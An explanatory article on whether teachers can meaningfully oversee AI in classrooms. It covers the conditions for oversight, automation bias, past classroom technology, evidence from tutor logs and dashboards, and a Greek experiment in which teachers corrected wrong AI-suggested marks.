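# Can teachers provide meaningful human oversight of AI in classrooms?

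## What it means for a teacher to oversee AI

Human oversight of AI in schools means that a person, usually the classroom teacher, checks what an AI system does and can change or stop it. For example, a teacher might upload thirty essays to a marking program, which returns a draft mark and a short comment for each. The teacher can accept or edit each mark. Students see nothing until the teacher approves the list, so only the teacher can correct a wrong mark before it reaches a student.

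Schools, software companies and lawmakers rely on teachers to check the output of classroom AI before it is used, and some laws now require this check. Oversight has to cover more than marking, because teachers are expected to catch errors by the AI, misuse by students, and harmful influence on students.

An error is a wrong output, such as a mark that is far too high, a worksheet with a false date, or an unsuitable exercise from an adaptive tutor (software that chooses each student's next exercise based on their earlier answers). The teacher can normally see the output and can often check it against a standard outside the AI, such as a rubric, an answer key or a textbook.

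When a student misuses AI, the AI itself may have worked perfectly. A student asks a chatbot for an essay and hands it in, and the teacher sees the essay but not the conversation behind it. Using AI is also misuse only if it breaks a rule, and many schools have not written one. Citing Stanford University's AI Index, Constantin (2026) reports in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* that only half of American middle and high schools have an AI policy, and that just 6% of the teachers in those schools call it clear. Among students, 47% had wanted to use AI for a task but were unsure whether the rules allowed it.

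A chatbot can harm a student by giving dangerous advice, but it can also do harm by being too convenient, even when its output is correct and no rule is broken. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking*, 38% of the teenagers who use AI said that having it leads them to generate fewer ideas of their own, though 66% said it helps them understand their schoolwork. To catch this harm, a teacher would have to notice a change in a student over weeks, because checking work against an answer key would not reveal it.

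### Where schools use AI

AI enters schools through teachers' tools, students' chatbots, and the scoring of state tests. Much of the recent growth comes from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers train these models on text so that they can produce text.

About three in five American teachers use AI. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which interviewed 545 teachers in April and May, 62% had used it for some of their work. Gallup's figure for last year was 59%, according to *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026). Growth may have paused, since *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported in November that educators' use had held steady over the past year.

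Few of these teachers use AI for marking. Among the AI users Ipsos interviewed, 69% had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials and 52% to plan lessons, but only 15% for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all teachers. A year earlier, the Walton Family Foundation (2025) reported 16% for grading among teachers who used AI at least monthly. The two polls worded the question differently, but they show no sharp rise in AI marking. So a teacher who checks AI output today is more likely to be checking a quiz than a mark, and an error in a quiz's answer key affects the whole class.

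Estimates of student use run from half to more than four fifths, mostly because pollsters ask different groups different questions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, found that 86% of students had used AI in the 2024–25 school year but only 50% had used it for school. Its student sample was 1,030 high school students, according to Government Technology. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) covers people aged 12 to 29 who were enrolled in school or college. The share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, eSchool News (2026) reported. The AI Index figure for high school and college students combined is four in five. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) found in November that use was still rising fast among teenagers and that richer parents encouraged it more.

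Much of students' AI use happens out of the teacher's sight. In the Ipsos poll, 56% of teachers said their students never used AI in the classroom in a normal week, and only 21% said their school provided AI software for students. The common uses also leave little trace. According to Constantin, high school students in the AI Index data mostly use AI to find sources (51%), edit or revise essays (50%) and brainstorm (50%).

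Massachusetts and Texas have both used software to score students' written answers on state tests, where the students' own teachers are not given draft marks to approve.

### Five conditions for meaningful oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or its effects. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, so a person who can only watch a system fail does not meet their standard.

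The teacher can correct the seventeenth mark from the earlier example only if five conditions are met. The teacher has to see the mark next to the essay, recognize that it is wrong, have time to get that far down the list, be able to change it, and actually change it. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other four are met.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail with the thirty marks | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues |
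|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The teacher can see what the AI produced or said | The list shows the marks but hides the comments that students will read | Epistemic access |
| Recognition | The teacher can tell that it is wrong or harmful | The essay is about a novel the teacher has never read | Epistemic access, and the attention part of self-control |
| Time | The teacher has enough working time to do the check | Marks are due in the morning | None; they treat time pressure as an obstacle |
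| Power | The teacher can change the result or stop the system | The software has already sent the marks to parents | Causal power |
| Willingness | The teacher does overrule the AI after seeing that it is wrong | The teacher lets a generous mark stand to avoid an argument | Fitting intentions, and the follow-through part of self-control |

Sterz and colleagues have four conditions, which don't correspond exactly to the ones used here. Their "epistemic access" covers everything the overseer needs to know about the situation. For schools, it makes sense to split this into access and recognition because the remedies differ. A software company can give access by showing the teacher a record of the conversation, but recognition depends on what the teacher knows. Their "self-control" means being able to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Here, attention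 belongs with recognition, because a teacher whose mind has wandered does not notice the wrong mark, and following through belongs with willingness.

Time has its own row because checking a mark properly means reading the essay, and reading is most of the work of marking. Reading thirty essays at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, while pressing "accept" thirty times takes a minute or two. If a school buys the program to save that time, it cannot also count on the teacher to read every essay.

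Estimates of how much time AI saves teachers differ. The Walton Family Foundation reported that teachers who use AI at least weekly save an average of 5.9 hours a week. In the Ipsos poll, which counted everyone who had ever used AI for their work, only 8% saved more than five hours and 43% saved less than one hour or nothing. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reported that half of teachers in Britain said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* reported that the freed time goes into other work. These figures do not separate the time teachers save by drafting faster from the time they save by not checking the draft.

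Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options" that only appear to give an overseer power, such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that the workplace ignores by default. A button that lets a teacher edit a mark is of little use if the software's next update restores the old one.

Much of a teacher's willingness to oversee AI depends on how the school sets up the job, not only on the teacher's character. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who has to file a report after every override (a decision to replace what the system produced) may let known errors pass. They also describe a conflict of roles when the same person oversees a system and uses it to get work done, as a teacher does with AI-drafted marks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely. In *Most Teachers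 Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Malek Ash and Senseman reported on a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers in early 2026. The survey found that 58% had received no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback, so a teacher who approves AI-drafted marks without reading them may not be breaking any rule.

All five conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes: a spelling quiz needs less than a final exam. They also bear on blame. On the account that Sterz and colleagues give, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only with causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If that is right, a school cannot make a teacher responsible for an AI's mistakes just by naming the teacher as the safeguard. (They caution against reading this as a legal claim.)

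### Two kinds of non-specialist

Critics of relying on teachers to check AI output often point out that teachers are not AI specialists. This can mean that most teachers have no training in how AI systems work, or that some teach outside their own subject, like a historian who covers a physics class.

For catching errors, not knowing the subject is probably a bigger handicap than not knowing how AI works. A history teacher who has never heard of a language model can spot a wrong battle date on a worksheet that an AI engineer who knows no history would miss. Sterz and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where physicians with more expertise in a disease are better placed to know when a system has misdiagnosed it. A good standard helps people who don't know the subject, since anyone can compare an answer with an answer key, but it helps less with an essay, because applying the rubric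 takes knowledge of the subject.

Knowing something about AI still matters, because AI makes errors where a teacher would not expect them. A student who can solve the hard problems can nearly always solve the easy ones, so an experienced marker knows which answers to check closely. AI does not reliably follow that pattern. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) called the abilities of leading systems "jagged": as of February, they answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image. A teacher who spot-checks only the hard items could miss errors on the easy ones.

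### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Even a teacher with the right knowledge can fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag, an error of omission. A teacher makes an error of commission when the program gives a muddled essay 16 out of 20 and the teacher notices the muddle but leaves the mark, thinking the program has probably detected something. A teacher makes an error of omission when the program marks four of thirty essays "needs review" and the teacher reads only those four, missing a wrong mark among the other twenty-six. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection as a help to overseers, but it can help only if the program is good at identifying its own mistakes.

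Anchoring looks similar but has a different cause. A first number or draft pulls later judgements towards it, whoever supplied it. If a colleague had pencilled 16 on the essay, the teacher's own mark would probably have drifted towards 16 as well. So an experiment in which teachers move towards an AI's marks does not by itself show that they defer to machines. To show that, it would need a second group who see the same marks but believe a person gave them. The usual remedy for anchoring is for the overseer to judge before seeing the machine's output. With essays, the teacher would have to mark all thirty before opening the list, which would remove the time saving.

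Some people make the opposite error and overrule a machine that was right, because they distrust algorithms or are confident in themselves. A high rate of overrides can therefore be mistaken for careful oversight. Suppose three of the thirty marks are wrong, and a teacher changes six marks, one of them wrong and five of them right. The teacher has corrected one error and added five, so the class ends up with seven wrong marks. If the teacher had approved the list unread, there would have been three.

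Better AI does not remove the problem and may make monitoring harder. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, and then they ask the same people to watch the automation and step in when it fails. But even a motivated person, Bainbridge noted, cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator's skill also fades without practice, so it is weakest when the machine fails and the operator has to take over.

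Teachers who carefully check the marks given by an accurate program will usually find no serious errors. If the program gets one mark in a hundred badly wrong, a teacher with classes of thirty will meet such a mark about once in every three or four sets. If it gets one in a thousand badly wrong, that falls to about once in thirty-three sets, or roughly once a year for a class that hands in work every week. Sterz and colleagues grant that it is rational to attend to other things when a system works this well. They call the result "learned carelessness", a phrase they borrow from the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey.

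Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to classrooms. A plant operator has to monitor a process as it runs, while a teacher can take a break from an essay and return to it later. The half-hour limit on attention therefore matters less in a classroom than the risk that teachers gradually stop checking. The loss of skill may matter more, since a teacher who stops marking also stops practising the judgement needed for checking.

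Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the experimental evidence found that people monitor automation worse when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most of a teacher's working day. It also found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. Sterz and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They call the overall record mixed, because practice with a system's actual errors can help people spot them later, and operators have caught a machine's mistakes in some documented cases. Ben Green, a critic they cite, analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight and came to a stricter conclusion, that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do it.

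## How teachers treated earlier classroom technology

Some of the evidence that Green asks for already exists. For most of the last century, reformers brought film projectors, radios, televisions and computers into classrooms, and more recent classroom software logs how teachers use it. None of these technologies could write essays or hold conversations, but teachers faced a similar choice with each of them about whether to use it as its makers intended, adapt it or leave it alone.

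### Teachers kept what fitted the classroom

The historian Larry Cuban recalls in *Being Skeptical of Technology* that he began studying classroom technology in the early 1980s, when the first personal computers reached schools. His first book on the subject, *Teachers and Machines* (1986), goes back to 1920 and covers film, radio, television and early computers. Reformers promised that each would transform teaching. MIT News quotes Thomas Edison's 1913 prediction that motion pictures would completely change the school system within ten years.

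Most teachers did not use film, radio or television in their classrooms. Writing in Education Week (1996), Cuban described a few serious users of film and radio by the 1950s, while a large majority of teachers used neither. Television showed a similar pattern within twenty years of entering classrooms. Teachers did adopt two simpler devices, the overhead projector and the mimeograph, which duplicated worksheets.

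Cuban explained teachers' choice of tools by the demands of the job rather than by the teacher's character. One adult has to keep order among thirty students, cover a set curriculum and stop when the bell rings. Within those limits, teachers pick the tools that solve a problem they already have, which Cuban called "situationally constrained choice". To show a film, a teacher had to find one that matched the week's lesson, get hold of a projector and hope it worked. With a mimeograph, the same teacher could print thirty copies of an exercise and use them the next morning.

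In Education Week (1993), Cuban proposed the caption "Computer meets classroom; classroom wins." It still fitted what he found for *Oversold and Underused* (2001). He studied preschools and kindergartens, high schools and universities in Silicon Valley, where a shortage of computers was unlikely to explain low use, and found that most teachers used computers rarely or used them to continue teaching as before.

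Cuban's work is better evidence on who used a machine than on who supervised it well. His proportions for the decades before software logs are rough because he had to rely on scattered sources. Leaving a machine alone may also have been a sound decision, since a teacher who ignored the classroom radio may have lost nothing.

His account fits the Ipsos poll, in which teachers used AI far more for making classroom materials than for grading. A program that drafts a quiz does much the same job as a mimeograph. Checking the quiz takes the teacher's time, and the class sees no difference unless the quiz had an error. If teachers keep choosing what solves an immediate problem, they will adopt AI drafting much faster than they adopt the habit of checking it.

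The people who buy the software may not notice this gap. Cuban attributed the appeal of classroom machines to a dream of productivity, "students acquiring more information with the same and even less teacher effort", and added that educators "but not necessarily teachers" had a passion for technology. An administrator who buys a program to reduce teachers' effort has a reason not to ask how much effort they will spend checking it.

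### Barriers outside the teacher and within

Peggy Ertmer's *Addressing first- and second-order barriers to change* (1999) drew a distinction that many later studies use. First-order barriers lie outside the teacher, such as a lack of equipment, training or support. Second-order barriers are internal and include beliefs about how students learn, low confidence, and doubts about whether the technology is worth using. Training had traditionally dealt with first-order barriers, such as by showing teachers how to operate a computer.

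Coleman et al. (2016) reported that those barriers had declined but many teachers still did not use computing across the curriculum, so researchers paid more attention to teachers' beliefs. Coleman et al. also cite Ertmer's suggestion that teachers with internal barriers may blame external ones.

Teachers' use of technology depends on more than their beliefs. In 2012, Ertmer and four colleagues studied twelve teachers who had won awards for their use of technology, and even they had problems with money, access, time and state standards. A school's wealth also seems to matter. In advantaged American schools, a change in teachers' beliefs can make up for some shortages of equipment and support, while in disadvantaged schools it achieves little until someone fixes the shortages.

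Three of the five conditions for oversight, namely access, time and power, depend mostly on things outside the teacher. The other two, recognition and willingness, depend more on what the teacher knows and believes. A software company can add a screen for reviewing AI-drafted marks, but a teacher who thinks the program marks better than people do has little reason to open it. Ertmer's distinction concerns using technology rather than supervising it, so it should be applied here with some care. Confidence in a tool helps a teacher adopt it but may also lead the teacher to check it less. An observer also can't tell just by watching whether a teacher who doesn't check lacks the time or the willingness.

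### Moving students on before they had mastered the work

Adaptive tutors, unlike film projectors, let teachers overrule the software's assessment of a particular student. Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, made by Carnegie Learning, is based on mastery learning, the principle that students should master one topic before they start the next. The software estimates from a student's answers which skills the student has mastered, and it opens the next section once the student has mastered them all. But a teacher can move a student forwards or backwards to another section at any time, whatever the estimate.

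Israni, Pane and Sales (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, calculated how often teachers did this from the logs of 4,460 students in 18 high schools that had taken part in a randomized trial of the tutor. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran the trial over two school years, with a new group of students each year. Each section a student worked on ended in one of four ways. The following percentages are based on the paper's counts.

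| How the section ended | All states, year 1 | All states, year 2 | Texas, year 1 | Texas, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student mastered it | 85% | 81% | 84% | 59% |
| The software moved the student on without mastery, after the problems ran out | 13% | 15% | 9% | 12% |
| The teacher moved the student | 1% | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| The student was still in it when use of the software stopped | 1% | 2% | 4% | 15% |

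Overrides were rare except in Texas. In the other states combined, teachers moved students out of fewer than 1% of sections in either year.

When students moved past material they had not mastered, it was most often the software that moved them. It did so sixteen times as often as teachers in the first year and seven times as often in the second. Teachers who wanted to protect mastery could have looked for these students and sent some of them back, but only 2% of teachers' logged moves in the first year and 8% in the second took a student to an earlier unit. Some teachers may have helped these students in person instead, which the logs would not record.

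Teachers seem to have had several motives for moving students forward. In about 40% of the overrides in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan, at least three quarters of the student's classmates had already finished with the section, so the teacher was probably helping the student catch up. In Texas in the second year, teachers often moved many students out of the same section on the same day. They also did this more in the second half of the year, which would fit preparation for a state test. Michigan teachers moved almost every student out of certain sections, perhaps because they thought those sections weren't worth the time.

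Individual teachers explain little of the variation in overrides. In the second year, differences between schools accounted for 43% of it and differences between states for 21%, compared with 6% for classrooms and 1% for students. Israni and colleagues conclude that broader policies largely determined when teachers overrode the software. So a school that counts overrides to judge how well its teachers supervise the software may mostly be measuring the effect of its own instructions.

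Students whom a teacher had moved at least once scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final algebra test than similar classmates. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are around the average. The tutor's benefit in the second year was about 0.2 standard deviations, so a loss of 0.15 would cancel roughly three quarters of it.

The estimate is uncertain because the overrides were not random. Teachers often moved students who had fallen behind and might have scored lower anyway. Israni and colleagues adjusted for earlier test scores and students' backgrounds, but they calculated that an unmeasured factor as influential as the earlier test score could shrink the loss almost to nothing or nearly double it. The effect also varied widely between classrooms and was positive in some.

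An override can therefore be good judgement or the loss of a safeguard, and the log records both the same way. Suppose the tutor keeps a student on unit conversions for a third week while the rest of the class has reached linear equations. A teacher who moves the student ahead may know that the gap is small and that being left behind would do more damage, or may be taking away the practice the student most needed. The trial's overall results don't show which is more common. The tutor had no significant benefit in the first year and raised scores in the second, when teachers and schools departed from its standard sequence more often.

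### Glasses that showed who was stuck

To overrule tutoring software sensibly, a teacher has to know how each student is doing, which is hard when thirty students are working on separate screens. Teachers can't rely on raised hands either. Kenneth Holstein, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Hechinger Report that people generally assume the students who need help most are the least likely to ask. *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes how he worked with teachers to design Lumilo, a pair of mixed-reality glasses.

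A teacher wearing the glasses sees the classroom overlaid with symbols that show each student's state in the tutoring software. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) defines four of these states. A student is "idle" after two minutes without acting in the software. "Struggle" means three or more attempts at a skill without mastering it, and "misuse" covers rapid guessing and hint abuse. A student is "doing well" if less than 20% of their last ten actions were errors. One teacher told Carnegie Mellon University that they had noticed a student's missing negative sign and corrected it from across the room.

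Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven tested the glasses in 2018 with 286 middle school students in 18 classrooms, taught by eight teachers. They compared lessons with the tutor as usual, lessons in which the teacher had only basic monitoring information, and lessons in which the teacher had Lumilo's full analysis. Students learned most with the full analysis, and the results suggested that it could also narrow the gap between students of different starting ability.

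Part of the benefit may have come from students knowing that the teacher could see what they were doing. Tes reported that students were less likely to "game" the program even when teachers had only basic data, and the researchers thought the monitoring itself might have motivated them. If so, some of the benefit would probably fade once students realized nobody was looking.

Lumilo is the most encouraging of these cases because it gave teachers information during the lesson, while they could still act on it. It addresses a weakness of AI tutors, which can keep setting exercises for a student who has stopped learning from them. But its symbols are based on the software's assessment of each student, so they would not reveal a mistake in that assessment. A student who copied every answer from a neighbour would make few errors and appear to be doing well.

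The glasses never became an ordinary classroom tool. The teacher in The Hechinger Report's story found them too heavy to wear for long. Carnegie Mellon is working on a successor, Lumilo 2, with a federal grant of almost $2 million that runs until June 2027, according to IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024).

In everyday lessons, teachers do not always use information about who is stuck to decide whom to help. Jin and colleagues analysed 1.4 million interactions between 339 students and MATHia, Carnegie Learning's current tutor, together with teachers' own records of which students they had visited. The data came from 14 classes at ten American schools in 2022–23. According to AlphaGalileo's *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly*, the teachers could see all of it on their dashboards. Students who had received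 help earlier were more likely to receive it again, even after accounting for who was idle or struggling at the time. Teachers did not give idle students sustained attention from one session to the next. The help coincided with learning in the same session but did not predict faster learning in later ones.

Teachers describe their priorities differently. Jin and colleagues also interviewed nine mathematics teachers, who most often named idleness and misuse as the strongest reasons to visit a student. Several said they wanted to spread their attention fairly, and one said that a student who had already been helped twice should probably get one-to-one support later. Teachers may return to the same students because they know who needs help, or because those students come to mind first. Researchers cannot tell which from the logs. In either case, a quiet student can sit idle while the teacher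 helps others.

### Reports that nobody opens

A live alert reaches a teacher who is already in the room. Many platforms instead put the information in a report, which provides no oversight unless the teacher remembers to open it. On ASSISTments, an American mathematics platform, teachers opened the report for only 54% of the roughly 122,000 assignments they set between July 2023 and June 2024.

Among teachers new to ASSISTments, 75% of those who saw a pop-up reminder about the report opened it for their first assignment, compared with 63% of those who did not see one. When the pop-up led a teacher to open the report, more of the class completed the next assignment, but students did not clearly do better on it.

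Eedi, a British mathematics platform that later hosted a trial of a human-supervised AI tutor, says teachers' use of its data explains why one of its earlier trials succeeded and another did not. Each wrong answer to the platform's questions points to a particular misconception, and the platform shows the teacher which misconceptions the class has. Eedi reports that after two years, pupils who used the platform were 0.30 standard deviations ahead of a control group. In a separate one-year trial, the difference was 0.10, too small to rule out chance. An outside evaluator, WhatWorked Education, did both analyses.

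In *AI in Education #7*, Craig Barton of Eedi attributes the gap between the two trials to what teachers did with the homework results. In the successful trial, teachers opened the next day's lesson with the homework question that pupils had answered worst. In the other trial, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in the classroom, and most set the homework without following it up.

This is plausible, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to show it. For the one-year trial, Eedi deliberately recruited schools without a digital mathematics platform, and many of them were hostile to the idea. Teachers there often taught both an Eedi class and a comparison class, and some put little effort into Eedi. The two-year trial began with 20 schools and finished with nine.

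The trials' results are also much more alike when compared after the same length of time. At twelve months the effect was 0.17 in the successful trial and 0.10 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. In an earlier Eedi article, *How to raise attainment in mathematics*, Barton reported that 36% of teachers used the misconceptions to plan later lessons in what appears to be the first year of the successful trial. So even in that trial, most teachers may not have used the data in that way.

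### Chatbots came without a school's decision

People in school systems chose to bring projectors, tutors and dashboards into classrooms. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that chatbots came differently, so the older pattern may not hold. Schools plan for, assess and buy most technology, whereas chatbots simply appeared at students' and teachers' fingertips, according to an interview published by Learning Forward (2024). Reich says AI "crashes the party and then starts rearranging the furniture" in AM 920 The Answer's *What past education technology failures can teach us about the future*. He and the producer Jesse Dukes call chatbots an "arrival technology" in a preprint that they introduce in TeachLab's *AI Summarizes Our Paper About AI* (2024).

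Teachers in the 1960s could keep television out of a lesson by leaving the set off, but Reich is right that teachers can't keep chatbots out of homework by ignoring them. In a podcast carried by KQED, Reich and Dukes tell the story of Devon O'Neil, a teacher who discovered in 2023 that students were pasting questions into Microsoft's Copilot, which no school had to buy for them, and copying the answers into their documents, sometimes without changing a word.

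Oversight is also harder when the student brings the technology. Carnegie Learning gave teachers a control for moving students, and Lumilo gave them a live view of students' work. Teachers normally have neither when a student uses a private chatbot account. The older evidence comes from teachers who had some access or power and often made little use of it, so it is likely too optimistic a guide to private chatbot use.

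The objection is weaker as a reason to expect teachers to behave differently. They still have a class to run and a curriculum to cover, the limits Cuban thought decisive. Reich himself expects much to stay the same. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026), which draws on interviews with 120 teachers and students, he says that new tools tend to extend old habits and usually bring modest gains. He writes in New England Diary that he has never found a school system that adopted a new digital technology quickly and saw lasting benefits for its students.

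The web is a partial precedent for AI in classrooms. Schools taught students to judge websites with checklists such as the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). In an article reprinted by AM 920 The Answer, Reich points out that the test had little evidence behind it when it was invented, and that many current ideas for teaching with AI have no more. Good evidence for the web took a decade or more to emerge, and he expects the same for AI. If he is right, teachers will have to supervise chatbots for years before anyone can tell them which checking methods are effective.

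Schools still choose some classroom AI, including most marking programs and adaptive tutors. Phi Delta Kappan describes three ways generative AI enters a school: students start using it, teachers start using it, or it appears as a new feature in other software. Teachers can see some of students' private AI use by bringing it into the open. In the magazine's example, a teacher called Mr. Hunt, who had no guidance or policy from his school, told students to open ChatGPT in class, without hiding the tab, and have it rewrite the abstracts of academic papers for a ninth grader. When AI appears as a feature in software the school already pays for, the school can at least ask the vendor for a record of what the AI produced and a way to turn the feature off.

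## An experiment on correcting wrong marks in Greece

A record of an AI's output and a way to turn it off help only if the teacher is willing to overrule the AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested that willingness with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. They showed each teacher a student's work with a wrong mark, said that either a colleague or an AI had given it, and asked what mark the work deserved.

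### The same wrong mark under two labels

The teachers worked in ordinary day schools across the country and answered online, typically in about seven minutes. Each saw one exercise in their own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, and a checklist that labelled each of the five parts of the student's answer as correct or incorrect. Each part was worth two points, so a teacher could find the fair mark out of ten by counting the correct parts.

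The suggested mark was always 5. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the suggestion was three points too low. In the lenient version, one part was correct, so the work deserved a 2 and the suggestion was three points too high. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one version and one label, colleague or AI, which made four groups.

Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", which is how far the teacher's mark was from the fair mark in either direction. In the harsh version, where the fair mark was 8, a teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who gave a 7 or a 9 had a gap of 1.

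The mark was the same under both labels, so the experiment can separate deference to a machine from ordinary anchoring. It also gave teachers most of what they need for oversight: they could see the work and the mark, the checklist showed that the mark was wrong, they could enter a different one, and they had no deadline. If they still left the mark uncorrected, the main remaining explanation was that they were unwilling to change it.

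Some respondents may have failed to recognize the wrong mark because they skipped the checklist. Random assignment should have spread these respondents evenly across the labels, so careless reading could explain part of the gap that appeared under both labels, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between the two.

### How much of the error remained

| | Harsh error (5 for work worth 8) | Lenient error (5 for work worth 2) |
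|---|---|---|
| Average gap, colleague's label | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Average gap, AI label | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Gap as a share of the three-point error, colleague's label | 46% | 64% |
| Gap as a share of the three-point error, AI label | 53% | 60% |
| Adjusted difference, AI minus colleague (95% interval) | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Goulas and colleagues report that when the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. They got this figure by dividing 0.300 by 1.384. The 0.300 is a difference adjusted for the teachers' age, education, subject, county and other characteristics, while the raw averages differ by only 0.200, or about 14%. The 95% interval around the adjusted figure runs from roughly 8% to 36%, so the experiment is better evidence that the label has an effect than of how large the effect is.

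Teachers did badly under both labels. Even when they believed a colleague had given the 5, their marks were on average almost 1.4 points from the fair one, so nearly half of a three-point error remained. Under the AI label, the gap was another 0.2 or 0.3 points wider. A school that replaced the AI with a human first marker could expect to remove only that extra error.

An average gap of 1.5 could mean that every teacher moved halfway from 5 to 8, or that half of them gave an 8 and the other half kept the 5. Goulas and colleagues say the teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark. But their experiment had no group that marked without a suggestion, so they can't tell how much of the gap the suggested 5 caused.

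Some teachers might have departed from the checklist anyway. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers said they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account when they mark. One asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A teacher who thinks this way might knowingly give a 4 to work worth a 2, which may be one reason the lenient gaps were larger.

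The label made no significant difference to lenient errors, but that estimate is imprecise, and its interval includes +0.3, the size of the effect for harsh errors. Goulas and colleagues report that analysing both versions together showed a significant difference between the two. They also found that the harsh result held when they moved the fair mark by a point or dropped marks that overshot it.

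The contrast between harsh and lenient errors still needs to be replicated. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, preregistered the experiment as having 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. The public registration does not mention harsh and lenient versions, yet the main finding depends on that split. Averaged over both versions, the adjusted effect of the AI label is only about 0.1 points.

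### Which teachers deferred most

For harsh errors, the AI label had a larger than average effect among teachers younger than 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), those who taught humanities (0.53) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49). The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those who taught science and mathematics, and those less confident with technology. The label had no significant effect for lenient errors in any group.

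These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two groups barely differ, and Goulas and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. "Younger" only means below the sample's median age. Teachers rated their own literacy from −5 to +5, and at least half chose 4 or 5, so the ratings may have measured confidence more than skill.

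Megalokonomou was less cautious in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, which describes these teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. It is safer to conclude that the experiment gives no evidence that they check better than their colleagues. That is still useful to a school that would otherwise ask its keenest AI user to do the checking.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that humanities teachers deferred more because AI advice has more influence where marking criteria are ambiguous. But the criteria in this task were not ambiguous, because humanities teachers had the same kind of checklist as everyone else. If the explanation is right, these teachers must have brought a habit from their usual marking to this task.

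### Did teachers think the AI was more able?

After marking, the teachers rated the source of the 5 on its ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate factor. For harsh errors, they attributed 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%, to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that when the machine is strict, "people read that as competence."

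The average ratings don't fit this explanation well. In both versions, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague. If teachers leave a harsh mark alone when they think well of whoever gave it, they should have corrected the AI more than the colleague, but they corrected it less. Goulas and colleagues point out that the AI's disadvantage was smaller in the harsh version than in the lenient one, but teachers still rated the AI lower. They also report that the AI label was associated with higher perceived competence in the harsh version, which is hard to reconcile with the averages.

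Another problem is that teachers gave the ratings after the mark, so a teacher who had just left a 5 unchanged had a reason to rate its source as able. Goulas and colleagues accept that the analysis is only suggestive. The comparison between the labels doesn't depend on this analysis, because the labels were randomly assigned, but the reason for the difference is still unknown.

The teachers were sceptical of AI marking, so enthusiasm for it does not explain the result. On the same scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0, and their rating of whether it was ethically acceptable was −1.3, although nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant and that "if anything, it went the other way".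 A school that finds its teachers sceptical of AI therefore cannot assume that they will correct its mistakes.

### What one script leaves open

Each teacher marked only one hypothetical script, and the result affected no real student. Goulas and colleagues say that the ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure of real marking could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgment. The experiment did not vary the size of the error or the suggested mark, and the teachers saw neither an explanation nor a record of the AI's past accuracy. The teachers in the sample were older than Greek teachers in general, with an average age of 49 compared with 40, and a larger share had doctorates.

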